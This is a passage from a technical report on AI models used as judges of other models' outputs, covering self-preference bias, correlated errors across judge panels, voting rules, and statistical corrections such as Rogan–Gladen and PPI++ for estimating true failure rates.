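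One of Gemini's captions described some wood as beehives and mentioned a beekeeper who was not in the photograph. Most of the other judges scored this caption below their averages. Gemini gave it a perfect 1.000, well above its average of 0.761.

Koyama and colleagues also looked for preferences between related models. Four of the 12 models contain a Qwen language model: Qwen2.5-VL, Molmo, Eagle2 and LLaVA-OneVision. These four gave one another 12 scores, of which 9 were positive, the second-highest count for any group of four. LLaVA-1.5 favoured its successors, giving LLaVA-NeXT a standardised score of 1.40 and LLaVA-OneVision 1.30.

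### Standardised scores and missed errors

These scores measure relative preference, so they can't be converted into a miss rate. With 12 judges, a self-score can't exceed about 3.3, and it reaches that limit whenever the other 11 judges give identical ratings, however small the gap between their rating and the twelfth. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.03 shows that its rating of its own captions was a clear outlier among the judges, but it doesn't show that the model passed many wrong captions.

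One unusual judge can also distort another model's self-score. In the test with references, LLaVA-1.5 gave Qwen2.5-VL's captions a very low score, which widened the spread across the judges and lowered Qwen2.5-VL's self-score to 0.49. Without LLaVA-1.5, the self-score would have been 0.93.

The scores also measure more than errors, because the judges had instructions to reward captions that selected the important content and to mark down redundant ones. A model that mentions the background in its own captions may reward other captions for doing so, even if it accepts no false statements as true.

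The beekeeper caption does contain false statements, but it may be an example of shared error rather than self-preference. Gemini presumably wrote "beekeeper" because it misread the photograph. If it made the same mistake as a judge, it would have found the caption accurate regardless of its source. The other published examples could have the same explanation. DeepSeek-VL2 called a bow a blowgun and LLaVA-1.5 called rice crispy balls marshmallows, and each then gave its own caption a score above its average.

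Why related models favour each other is just as uncertain. Koyama and colleagues suggest that reused connectors and overlapping training data are responsible. LLaVA-NeXT reuses LLaVA-1.5's connector and some of its training data, but both models also contain a CLIP encoder and a version of the language model Vicuna. Any of these could explain why LLaVA-1.5 favours LLaVA-NeXT.

LLaVA-OneVision is a better test because it uses a SigLIP encoder and a Qwen language model, neither of which is in LLaVA-1.5. But its training data includes descriptions that a LLaVA-NeXT model wrote. LLaVA-1.5's preference for it therefore fits the training-data explanation, though this is only one of 144 scores.

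The four Qwen-based models use different encoders: Molmo uses CLIP, LLaVA-OneVision uses SigLIP, Eagle2 combines SigLIP with a second encoder, and Qwen2.5-VL has its own. Their preference for one another therefore probably has more to do with the language model than with the encoder. But a shared language model can't be the only cause, because at least one other group of four, not all of them Qwen-based, had more positive scores. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, from different companies, also favoured each other strongly. Koyama and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate shared training data from similar architecture, partly because companies don't disclose either for closed models.

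As a remedy, they combined several judges into an ensemble called Pomms and fitted its weights to human ratings of captions. The version they chose for their main comparison combines GPT-4o, InternVL2.5-8B, Eagle2, LLaVA-OneVision and DeepSeek-VL2. It had a self-preference score of 0.15, compared with 1.08 for GPT-4o alone. It agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did on one benchmark (a Kendall correlation of 0.564, compared with 0.561) and slightly less well on another (0.590, compared with 0.615).

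The lower self-preference is partly a result of how it is calculated. The standardised scores measure distance from the average of all the judges, and a weighted average of several judges will usually lie closer to that average than any one of them does. If all five members misread the same photograph, Pomms would miss the error and still have a self-preference score near zero.

### Preference or better answers

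A model that rates its own answers highly may be right to do so. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared text models' verdicts on their own answers with the combined verdict of three other models. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against Llama 3.1 70B's, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. The three other models preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated itself. Small models greatly overrated themselves, and Qwen2.5-0.5B did so by 41.7 percentage points.

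More recent work on text is divided. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) tested ten judges and found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap between the scores it gave its own selections and the scores it gave other models' selections, but nearly every judge rated Kimi's selections among the best.

On medical questions, however, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge ranked its own answer 0.32 to 2.94 places higher than the rest of the panel did. The models with the best answers did not have the largest bias.

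The medical study also shows that self-preference doesn't necessarily lower a reported failure rate. A GPT model called Terra ranked its own answers above 93.7% of the competing ones, but it was a strict judge and scored them about 0.75 points lower, on a five-point scale, than the other judges did. A pipeline that flagged every score below a fixed threshold would probably report more failures in Terra's answers if Terra judged them than if another model did.

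*Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by collecting human ratings of 5,364 text responses from nine models. It then used a regression to estimate how many more points each judge gave its own responses than responses people had rated equally good. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave extra points to themselves and to other models in their families. Two older Claude models showed almost no bias, and Llama 3 8B marked itself down.

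However, the human ratings were noisy, and their Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) averaged only 0.28. A regression on noisy ratings removes only part of the difference in quality, so some of the apparent bias of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which were among the strongest of the nine, could reflect better responses.

Koyama's method should be less vulnerable to this objection because its second step removes the quality that the judges agree on as a group. But it doesn't rule out another explanation. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that got a question wrong is probably also bad at judging answers to it. The model may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right.

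One study separated self-preference from difficulty in judging by having each judge make two comparisons on the same text question. The judge compared its own wrong answer with a better one, then compared a different model's wrong answer with the same better one. The study counted only the difference between the judge's votes in the two comparisons as self-preference. Across nine datasets and 16 models, difficulty in judging accounted for an average of 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured, and about half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

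On one reading test, for example, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers an average probability of 30.0% of being the better choice. This was 6.5 points lower than it gave other models' wrong answers, so it showed no preference for its own. Some bias remained in other cases. On a test of helpfulness, Gemma 2 9B still favoured its own worse answers by 22.9 points.

For finding failures, the 36.5% matters more than the absence of self-preference, because the judge still voted for wrong answers more than a third of the time. The method also can't distinguish uncertainty from shared error. Kim and colleagues found that two models that are both wrong often give the same wrong answer. If the other model's wrong answer matches the judge's own, the judge may vote for it with full confidence, and the method will still count the vote as difficulty in judging.

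Chen, Wang and colleagues trained two different text models on the same data and found that self-preference fell in both, probably because the models' answers became more alike, so each judge had less basis for preferring its own. Rewriting both models' answers in a single style had a similar effect. But models trained on the same data may also learn the same mistakes, in which case the judge would miss more of the target's errors while appearing less biased.

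A version of Roytburg's test could show why Gemini scored its own beekeeper caption highly. Gemini would judge the same photograph with another model's caption that also mentions a beekeeper. If Gemini scored that caption just as highly, it was misreading the photograph, and a judge from another family would help only if it read the photograph correctly. If Gemini scored that caption lower, it was responding to something in its own wording, and rewriting captions in a neutral style before judging might be enough.

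## Do several judges together catch what one misses?

A judge from another model family helps only if it gets right what the target gets wrong, and it is hard to predict which judge will. One way to hedge is to have several judges vote. Suppose each judge misses 20% of the target's errors, independently of the others. A majority vote of three judges then misses an error only if at least two of them miss it, which happens 10.4% of the time. With nine judges, the miss rate falls to 2.0%.

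By the Condorcet jury theorem of 1785, a majority vote becomes more accurate as the panel grows if voters are independent and each is right more than half the time. The reverse holds if each is right less than half the time, so voting can do worse than a single judge when the judges share a blind spot. For example, if each judge misses 60% of the errors about which way a dog faces, a majority of nine will miss 73% of them, even if the judges err independently.

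### The effective number of judges

Count each verdict as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. If every judge errs at rate e, a single verdict has variance v = e(1 − e), and the average of n verdicts on the same item has variance

(v / n) · (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the error correlation (phi) averaged over all pairs of judges. For independent judges, ρ is 0 and the variance is v / n. The number of independent judges that would give the same variance is therefore

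effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For nine judges with ρ = 0.39, the effective number of judges is 9 / 4.12, or about 2.2. Adding more judges barely helps, because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, about 2.6 here. The first few additions matter most. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested panels of up to five judges and found that going from one judge to two reduced bias more than any later addition.

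The effective number measures how much independent evidence the votes contain. It doesn't predict the majority's accuracy, and a value of 2.2 doesn't mean that any two judges could replace the nine.

ρ can also mislead when the target model rarely errs. Nearly all the judges' mistakes in a random sample will then be false alarms, so ρ mostly measures whether they raise the same false alarms. Measuring whether they miss the same errors requires calculating ρ on outputs known to be wrong.

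### Panels tested on text

Four studies from 2026 measured the effective number for panels of language models. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models on whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and on a related two-choice task. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (Li, Yu and Li, 2026) tested 32 models on the same three datasets.

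*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) had five small open models choose the better of two responses, with two prompts per model. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) had seven models check whether a product's description supports a claim about it, such as "colour: silver", with three prompts per model.

| Study | Judges | Average error correlation | Effective number |
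|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.33–0.39 | 2.2–2.5 |
| Li, Yu and Li | 32 | 0.43–0.49 (implied) | 2.0–2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |

In Kohli's main test, 100 people had labelled each of 1,000 items, and their most common label counted as correct. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. The judges' majority vote was right on 72.0% of the items and the best single judge on 71.8%. If the judges' errors had been independent, the predicted figure for the vote was 94%. On the other two datasets, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points, although identifying that judge requires labels.

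All nine judges gave the same answer on 319 items, and 29 of those answers were wrong. Reviewing only the split votes would miss these 29 errors.

Some of the shared "errors" may reflect ambiguity, because the datasets include many items on which people disagree. Kohli estimates that even ten people would have an effective number of only 4.0 to 5.8. But on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine models still had an effective number of 2.7.

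Li, Yu and Li show that the effective number also depends on what the votes are for. If 60% of people choose one label, 30% another and 10% a third, a panel can be useful by reproducing that split. By this measure, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.75 randomly chosen people. A measure of how varied the models' deviations were gave an effective number of 4.2 to 6.5. For a pipeline that only passes or flags each output, the relevant number is the one based on right and wrong verdicts, which was about 2.

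Shared errors also make comparisons look more certain than they are. Ten judges voting on 100 pairs of responses produce 1,000 votes, but the votes on each pair are not independent. Hossain and colleagues drew 5,000 random samples of 100 pairs from one category of a benchmark. A test that treated every vote as independent found a significant difference in 79% of the samples, while a test that counted each pair once did so in 52%. In 28% of the samples, only the first test found a significant difference.

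That was the worst category, and in two others the share was at most 2%. The extra significant results weren't necessarily false, but the votes didn't justify that much confidence. Likewise, a pipeline that compares two targets on 100 images with ten judges has 100 observations per target.

Scarinci and colleagues found a clear benefit from voting. Their full panel was about 95% accurate, compared with 92.1% for the best single judge. However, when the panel's majority agreed with the label from the program that had generated the product text, the researchers accepted that label without review. They accepted 88.9% of the reference labels this way, so the majority was automatically scored as correct on those items.

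An expert checked 400 of the accepted labels and disagreed with 12. After weighting for how the sample was drawn, the estimated label error rate is about 2.4%, which would lower the panel's accuracy to about 93%. The best single judge's accuracy would change too, so it is unclear how much of the panel's three-point advantage would remain.

### Does it help to mix model families?

The studies seem to disagree about whether judges from different model families make less correlated errors than judges from the same family. In SynthAVE, the average error correlation was 0.53 within families and 0.34 across them. Three judges from different families using the same prompt averaged 91.8% accuracy, compared with 89.9% for three judges from one family using different prompts. Kohli found a much smaller difference in correlation, 0.44 within families and 0.39 across them. In Hossain's main test, the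 correlation was 0.08 lower within families than across them, but on another dataset it was 0.19 higher.

The studies disagree partly because they compared different things. A "family" in SynthAVE was one model with three differently worded prompts, so high correlation is unsurprising. Kohli compared different models from the same company. Hossain and colleagues also used one model per family, but one prompt asked it to choose between two responses and the other asked it to score each one. When a model chooses between two responses, their order can bias the choice. With that prompt, Mistral was right 96.7% of the time when the better response came first and 26.5% when it came second. Changing the format can therefore change a model's mistakes more than rewording the question does.

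In all of these studies, most of the error that judges share is common to different model families. If the correlation within families in SynthAVE fell from 0.53 to 0.34, its 21 judges would be equivalent to 2.7 independent judges instead of 2.6. Mixing families matters more in a small panel. By the same formula, three models given one prompt are equivalent to 1.8 independent judges, compared with 1.5 for one model given three prompts.

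Strong models from different companies can make especially similar errors. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 averaged 92% accuracy in one of Hossain's tests, but their error correlation was 0.56, so the three were equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges. A panel of six frontier models and five small open ones was equivalent to 3.8. Its majority vote was still slightly less accurate than that of the three strong models (91.5% against 93.3%). On a second dataset, about safety, the mixed panel was more accurate (71.3% against 68.0%).

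The low correlation between strong and weak judges is also partly due to their different error rates. The frontier models erred on about 11% of the pairs and the small ones on about 34%. Even if a small model made every one of a frontier model's mistakes, the phi between their errors would be only 0.49, because the small model would make many others too.

The measured average between the two groups was 0.07. Putting these averages into the miss-rate formula gives a rough estimate that a small model checking a frontier model's choices would miss about 43% of the errors, while another frontier model would miss about 48%. But only about 18% of the small model's flags would be real errors, compared with half of the other frontier model's.

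### Panels that look at images

None of these four studies used images. The closest evidence comes from *Hidden Clones* (2026), which analysed 17 vision-language models answering questions about images. By a related measure, the 17 models together were worth only 2 to 4 independent voters, and models from the same family made strongly correlated errors. These models were not judging other models' answers, but a judge that checks an answer by working out its own is doing the same task.

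A vote weighted by the models' calibrated confidence got 1.5% to 6.5% of the questions wrong although the best model got them right. Voting within each model family first, and then across families, raised accuracy on these questions by 18 to 26 percentage points. That is a gain of at most about 1.7 points over the whole benchmark, before subtracting any questions that the first method got right and the second gets wrong.

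Pomms, the ensemble of vision-language judges for captions, likewise agreed with people about as well as GPT-4o did alone. So the general finding for text, that a large panel is about as informative as a few independent judges, probably applies to images too. The exact numbers are unlikely to match, because vision-language judges can also share encoders and gaps in their captioned training data. On details such as direction, their errors could be much more correlated than they are on average across a benchmark.

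### When judges agree with one another more than with people

Judges whose errors are independent should be right more often than they agree with each other. If two such judges are each right on 80% of yes-or-no questions, they agree on 68%. If two judges with the same accuracy agree on 90% instead, both must be wrong on the same 15% of questions, which is three-quarters of each judge's errors.

Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, found this warning sign on all seven of their datasets with graded ratings. They had the judges rate essays, dialogues and answers on written criteria, and measured agreement with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. On HelpSteer2, a set of assistant replies, the judges' average agreement was 0.66 with one another and 0.31 with the human labels. Across all seven datasets, average agreement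 ranged from 0.38 to 0.70 among the judges and from 0.18 to 0.53 with the labels.

The pattern can also arise when the human labels are noisy or when people follow a convention that the judges don't know. For example, people gave one of the top two levels to 36.3% of the items in a set of learners' essays, while each of the first five judges tested did so for at most 4.2%. Lowering the threshold may be enough to correct such a difference in strictness. The same ambiguity arises for images in *VRIQ*, where the two judges disagreed with each other far less often than one of them disagreed with people.

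### Choosing a voting rule

A panel can flag an output if a majority of judges object, if any judge objects, or only if all of them do. Flagging on any objection catches more errors than a majority vote but raises more false alarms. The table applies these rules to 100,000 outputs, of which 100 are wrong, using three judges that each have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

In the last two columns, all three judges miss the same 10 errors and wrongly flag the same 999 correct outputs. Their remaining mistakes are independent.

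| Rule | Errors caught, independent | False alarms, independent | Errors caught, shared mistakes | False alarms, shared mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One judge | 80 | 1,998 | 80 | 1,998 |
| Any judge objects | 99 | 5,875 | 90 | 3,966 |
| At least two object | 90 | 118 | 87 | 1,029 |
| All three object | 51 | 1 | 63 | 999 |

When judges make mistakes independently, a majority vote catches more errors than one judge and nearly eliminates false alarms. When they share mistakes, the vote still catches more errors than one judge, but only about 8% of its flags are real errors, down from 43%. No voting rule can catch the 10 errors that all three judges miss.

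*Beyond Consensus* (2025) compared voting rules using 14 language models that marked outputs as valid or invalid. A majority vote caught only 19.2% of the invalid outputs. Flagging an output when at least four models objected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid ones. This is a useful gain, but it still missed more than two-thirds of the invalid outputs.

More elaborate ways of combining text judges have added little. Weighting Kohli's nine judges by their accuracy raised the result from 72.0% to 72.2%. In *SLMJury* (2026), the best of ten three-judge panels beat the best single judge by 0.06 points, and judges that debated did worse than the strongest participant alone. Choosing panel members more carefully may help a little. Li, Yu and Li started with the five or seven most accurate models and replaced one or two with less accurate models that made different mistakes. This raised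 accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 points, but they chose and scored the panels on the same items, so the gain is probably overstated.

### Combining unlike verifiers

A panel could also combine different kinds of verifier, such as an object detector, a vision-language judge and a text-only judge that reads a caption. A search found no study that measured how correlated the verifiers' errors are in such a panel.

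Rao and Callison-Burch come closest to testing this, though with text judges that differ in design. They tested Jev, a "decision model" that returns a probability for each permitted answer and writes no text. They compared 84 of its most confident mistakes with the verdicts of three ordinary language-model judges on the same items. 96.0% of those verdicts repeated Jev's wrong answer, compared with 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. For a second decision model, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%.

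Many of these mistakes are debatable. Of Jev's 72 confident errors on items with several human raters, 62 were on items where the raters disagreed. The second decision model is also a fine-tuned Qwen language model, so it is more similar to the other judges than its output format suggests. An object detector differs from a vision-language judge much more than this model does.

A detector can catch errors that two vision-language judges both miss. It did so on the 1,341 DASH images that were selected because they fooled both Llama 3.2-VL and Qwen2-VL. On these images, a majority vote of the detector and the two judges would have accepted the target model's error every time, while flagging an answer whenever any of the three objected would have caught every error.

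Different kinds of verifiers also can't all check the same claims. If the target describes a dog as facing left, only the vision-language judge may be able to check the direction. If the pipeline counts the other two verifiers as approving the answer, a majority vote can never flag the error. Each verifier should therefore vote only on claims it can check, even if that leaves only the vision-language judge to vote on the dog's direction.

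## How can a failure rate reported by an imperfect judge be corrected?

Voting can't reveal errors that every judge on the panel misses. But people can label a sample of the outputs to estimate how many such errors there are, and use that sample to correct the judge's reported failure rate.

### Undoing the judge's errors

Let p be the target's true failure rate, s the judge's sensitivity and c its specificity. Caught errors and false alarms together make up the flagged rate f:

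f = sp + (1 − c)(1 − p) = (s + c − 1)p + (1 − c).

Solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen correction:

true failure rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Rogan and Gladen published the correction in 1978 as a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. If a judge with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98% flags 2.078% of outputs, the corrected failure rate is (2.078% − 2%) / (80% − 2%), or 0.1%.

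Many papers write the formula for accuracy rather than failure rate, which swaps the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity". In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), "sensitivity" is the share of correct outputs that the judge passes, which this report calls specificity, and "specificity" is what this report calls sensitivity. Subtracting the paper's corrected accuracy from 1 gives the formula above.

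The correction needs both rates, because a judge's agreement with people reveals little about which way it errs. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) shows that if a judge agrees with the truth on a share r of outputs, the failure rate it reports can be off by up to 1 − r in either direction. The judge in *VRIQ* agreed with people 92.8% of the time, so based on that figure alone, its reported failure rate could be about 7 percentage points too high or too low.

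The denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J and is 0 for a judge that flags at random. Any error in the flagged rate is divided by J, so with a J of 0.28, an error of one percentage point becomes 3.6 points. If J is close to 0, the corrected rate can take almost any value, including values below 0% or above 100%.

Small errors in the judge's estimated rates also shift the corrected failure rate, by about (1 − p)/J times the error in specificity and p/J times the error in sensitivity, so errors in specificity matter far more when failures are rare. If we overestimated the specificity in the example above by half a point, the corrected failure rate would be 0.74% instead of 0.1%. Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, prove a similar result for their own method, in which errors in the assumed false-alarm rate cause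 most of the bias when failures are rare.

### A failure that vanishes from the flags

The correction can also go wrong when the judge is worse on some images than on others. Suppose a target fails on 30% of images of a suspect kind, such as animals seen from the side, and on 10% of ordinary images. The judge has the same weakness, so its sensitivity is 30% on the suspect images and 90% on the ordinary ones. Its specificity is 98% on both.

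| | Suspect images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 30% | 10% |
| Flagged by the judge | 10.4% | 10.8% |
| Corrected with a pooled sensitivity of 60% | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Corrected with each kind's own sensitivity | 30% | 10% |

The target fails three times as often on the suspect images, but the judge flags slightly fewer of them. We would measure a sensitivity of 60% on a calibration set with equal numbers of failures from each kind of image. Correcting with that figure raises both reported rates but still does not reveal the difference between the true rates.

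A random calibration sample with equal numbers of images from each kind would contain three times as many suspect failures, so the pooled sensitivity would be 45%. Both corrected rates would then be about 20%, which is the right average for the two kinds together. The overall failure rate would be accurate, but the systematic failure would stay hidden.

A reason to divide the images this way has to come from something other than the flags, such as a known weakness of the target's encoder, details that captions rarely mention, or images on which an object detector disagrees with the judge.

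### Starting from the human labels

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, takes the failure rate that people found in a labelled sample and uses the judge to adjust it. In a later version, PPI++, the estimate is

failure rate in the labelled sample + λ × (flagged rate on unlabelled outputs − flagged rate in the labelled sample).

Suppose people label 200 of the suspect images and find that the target failed on 33% of them. The judge flags 12% of this sample but only 10.4% of the unlabelled suspect images. The sample therefore probably contains slightly too many failures, so PPI++ lowers the estimate. With λ = 0.63, the result is 33 + 0.63 × (10.4 − 12), or about 32%.

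The original PPI sets λ to 1, while PPI++ chooses the value that makes the estimate least variable. With many unlabelled outputs, that value is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong minus the share of passed outputs that are wrong. For the suspect images, λ is 86.5% − 23.4%, or about 0.63. If a judge flagged at random, the two shares would be equal and λ would be 0, which leaves the human average unchanged. A weak judge therefore does little harm to the PPI++ estimate but makes the Rogan–Gladen correction unstable.

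PPI++ doesn't solve the problem of pooled labels, because with one labelled sample for both kinds of image, it would also estimate both failure rates at about 20%.

### Which method has the narrower interval

The next table gives approximate 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the two kinds of image. These margins apply when people label 200 random images of each kind and the judge checks an unlimited number of others.

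| | Suspect images | Ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±6.4 | ±4.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±13.7 | ±2.6 |
| PPI++ | ±5.8 | ±2.2 |

On the ordinary images, where the judge is accurate, both methods improve on the human labels alone. On the suspect images, the Rogan–Gladen margin is more than twice as wide as the margin from the human labels alone. The method uses those labels only to estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, not to estimate the failure rate directly.

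*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, with a large random labelled sample, even the original PPI is more precise than Rogan–Gladen unless the judge is perfect. When each verdict is either pass or flag, PPI++ with the best λ is as precise as any standard estimator can be. In simulations where the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were roughly ten times as wide as the PPI++ intervals.

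They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two chatbots' answers. They estimated how often Claude Opus 4 beat each of three other models, using human labels for a random 10% of the votes and a model judge for the rest. They repeated this 1,000 times with different random samples and measured coverage, the share of intervals that contained the true win rate. Intervals based on the raw verdicts had 0% coverage in some cases. The PPI++ intervals had close to the intended 90% coverage and were 27 to 30 points wide. The Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained the true win rate, but only because they were 76 to 96 points wide.

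Each sample had only about 40 to 50 human labels. By a rough calculation, these labels alone would have given intervals about 25 points wide, so the judges seem to have added nothing useful. The judges, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, were weak at this task, with J between 0.14 and 0.46.

Lee and colleagues report better results for Rogan–Gladen. In their simulations, which used 200 labels, the judge caught 70% of wrong outputs and passed 90% of correct ones. Coverage stayed close to 95% whatever the true failure rate, while intervals based on the raw verdicts almost never contained the true rate. On Chatbot Arena votes for six older models, coverage was 95% to 99%, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide, which is too wide to separate two similar models.

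They also worked out when Rogan–Gladen beats estimating the failure rate directly from the same human labels. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be above about 85%. Even when both are 90%, the true failure rate must be between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition, although GPT-4.1 mini did on an easier benchmark.

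Rogan–Gladen can give a narrower interval than PPI++ when a large calibration set already exists. If we knew the judge's rates on ordinary images exactly, 10,000 verdicts on a new target would give a margin of about ±0.7 points without any new labels. PPI++ always needs labels for the new target's own outputs.

### Dividing labels between wrong and correct outputs

For Rogan–Gladen, people can choose how many wrong and how many correct outputs to include in the calibration set. When the judge is fairly accurate, Lee and colleagues find that the interval is narrowest when

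wrong outputs / correct outputs ≈ f / (1 − f) × √((1 − s) / (1 − c)).

This is their result converted to failure rates. For the ordinary images, the ratio of wrong to correct outputs is about 0.27, so a set of 200 would have 43 wrong outputs and 157 correct ones, whereas a random sample of 200 would have about 20 wrong ones. Since s and c are unknown at the start, Lee and colleagues first label about ten wrong and ten correct outputs and use these labels to set the ratio. In their simulations, this gave narrower intervals than an equal split.

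In a search for failures, it is hard to collect a set number of wrong outputs for measuring the judge's sensitivity, because nobody knows which outputs are wrong until someone labels them. Using only errors the judge flagged doesn't work, because it caught all of them and its measured sensitivity would be 100%. Planted errors could supply the missing examples, but only if the judge catches them about as often as it catches the target model's own mistakes.

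### Reusing one calibration set for several targets

Lee and colleagues show that, for the Rogan–Gladen correction, a judge's sensitivity and specificity can be measured once and applied to new targets with different failure rates, as long as both stay the same across targets.

PPI doesn't have this advantage. Suppose a judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity, and the calibration target fails 30% of the time. The judge flags 28.4% of that target's outputs, so the original PPI adds 1.6 points. For a target that fails 10% of the time, the judge flags 10.8%, and adding the same 1.6 points gives 12.4%, while Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 10%.

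But a judge's sensitivity often depends on the target, especially if the judge and the target share errors. The suspect and ordinary images in the earlier example could instead be two targets, one of which shares the judge's blind spots. If the judge were calibrated on the other target, the correction would change the first target's flagged rate from 10.4% to 9.5%, when its true failure rate is 30%.

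Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this problem in real data. He compared two small language models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on text questions in biology and mathematics. The table gives Gemma's estimated accuracy minus Qwen's when Mistral Large is the judge, in percentage points with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology (true difference +4.8) | Mathematics (true difference +0.3) |
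|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Rogan–Gladen, shared calibration set | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate sets | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate sets | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, the shared correction made the raw result much worse. It put Gemma 33 points behind when it was 5 points ahead, and the interval was far from the true difference. Using separate sets removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead.

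Mistral Large had a J of only 0.09 on Gemma 3's biology answers, compared with 0.38 on Qwen's, and was especially bad at catching Gemma 3's wrong answers. A second judge, Gemma 4 31B, showed a similar gap (0.18 against 0.53). This judge is from the same family as Gemma 3, but that can't fully explain the gap, because Mistral Large had the same problem.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each target and reporting the difference with an interval. A clear difference rules out a shared calibration set, but sharing can still mislead when no clear difference appears. In mathematics, the interval included zero, yet the shared correction found a gap between two models that were practically equal. Checking the difference also requires labels for each target, which is much of the labeling that sharing was meant to avoid.

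### How many labels a judge can save

Dorner and colleagues prove that if the judge is no better than the model it evaluates, no unbiased correction method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge checks.

The limit comes from the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, PPI++ reduces the number of labels needed for a given precision by a share ρ². In the notation used here,

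ρ² = J² · p(1 − p) / (f(1 − f)).

The earlier example can show how shared errors affect this. The target and the judge each err on 20% of questions with two possible answers, and the judge flags every answer that differs from its own.

| Overlap between their errors | Judge's sensitivity | Labels saved |
|---|---|---|
| They never err on the same question | 100% | 38% |
| Their errors are independent | 80% | 26% |
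| Their errors correlate at phi = 0.5 | 40% | 11% |

In the first row, the judge catches every error but also raises one false alarm per error, which limits how many labels it can save. In the last row, 100 labels with the judge are equivalent to about 112 without it. A judge that resembles the target therefore misses more errors and requires more labels to find out how many it has missed.

In Dorner and colleagues' experiments on two text benchmarks, using a judge cut the number of labels needed by more than half only when a leading model judged much weaker ones. The models are from 2024, but the limit on these savings is mathematical and applies equally to newer models. It will matter most when judging the newest models, which are often as good as any available judge.

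The saving is even smaller when failures are rare. For the judge with 80% sensitivity and 98% specificity, ρ² is about 63% when half the outputs are wrong, but only 3% when 1 in 1,000 is wrong. At that lower rate, nearly all of the judge's flags are false alarms, so they provide little information about the failure rate.

Shen and colleagues try to make better use of a small number of labels by estimating the failure rate together with the judge's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, which they keep within ranges that the labels make plausible. On text tasks, this lowered the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with PPI++ and similar methods, but introduced a small bias. Dividing the outputs into groups by the judge's confidence and estimating each group separately lowered the error by up to about 30%, mostly when labels were scarce.

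### When the target improves and the judge doesn't

A calibration set can also go out of date. GenEval is a popular benchmark for image generators, with a fixed automatic evaluator that checks whether each picture matches its prompt. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the evaluator's judgments were close to people's when GenEval came out but have since drifted far from them, because the evaluator hasn't kept up with newer generators.

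*EPIC* (2026) presents a method for making generators follow prompts more closely. It reports that the original GenEval evaluator failed 227 pictures made with this method, and that GPT-5.5 judged 190 of these (83.7%) to be correct. The disagreements included colours, counts and positions. If GPT-5.5 was right, only about one in six of the reported failures was real. However, no people checked GPT-5.5's verdicts, and it reviewed only the pictures that had failed, so the audit could only raise the score.

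Some of this would happen even if the evaluator's error rates had stayed the same, because precision falls as failures become rarer. At 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity, precision drops from 92% for a generator that fails on 40% of prompts to 27% for one that fails on 2%. The Rogan–Gladen correction can account for this drop using the old calibration set.

A correction based on the judge's old sensitivity and specificity fails if the judge makes more mistakes on the newer images, for example because it handles their style or level of detail badly. The old values would then be wrong, and detecting this would require new labels.

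### Sending uncertain verdicts to people

People could review the cases a judge is likely to get wrong. Identifying those cases requires calibrated confidence, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts the judge gives with 90% confidence are correct.

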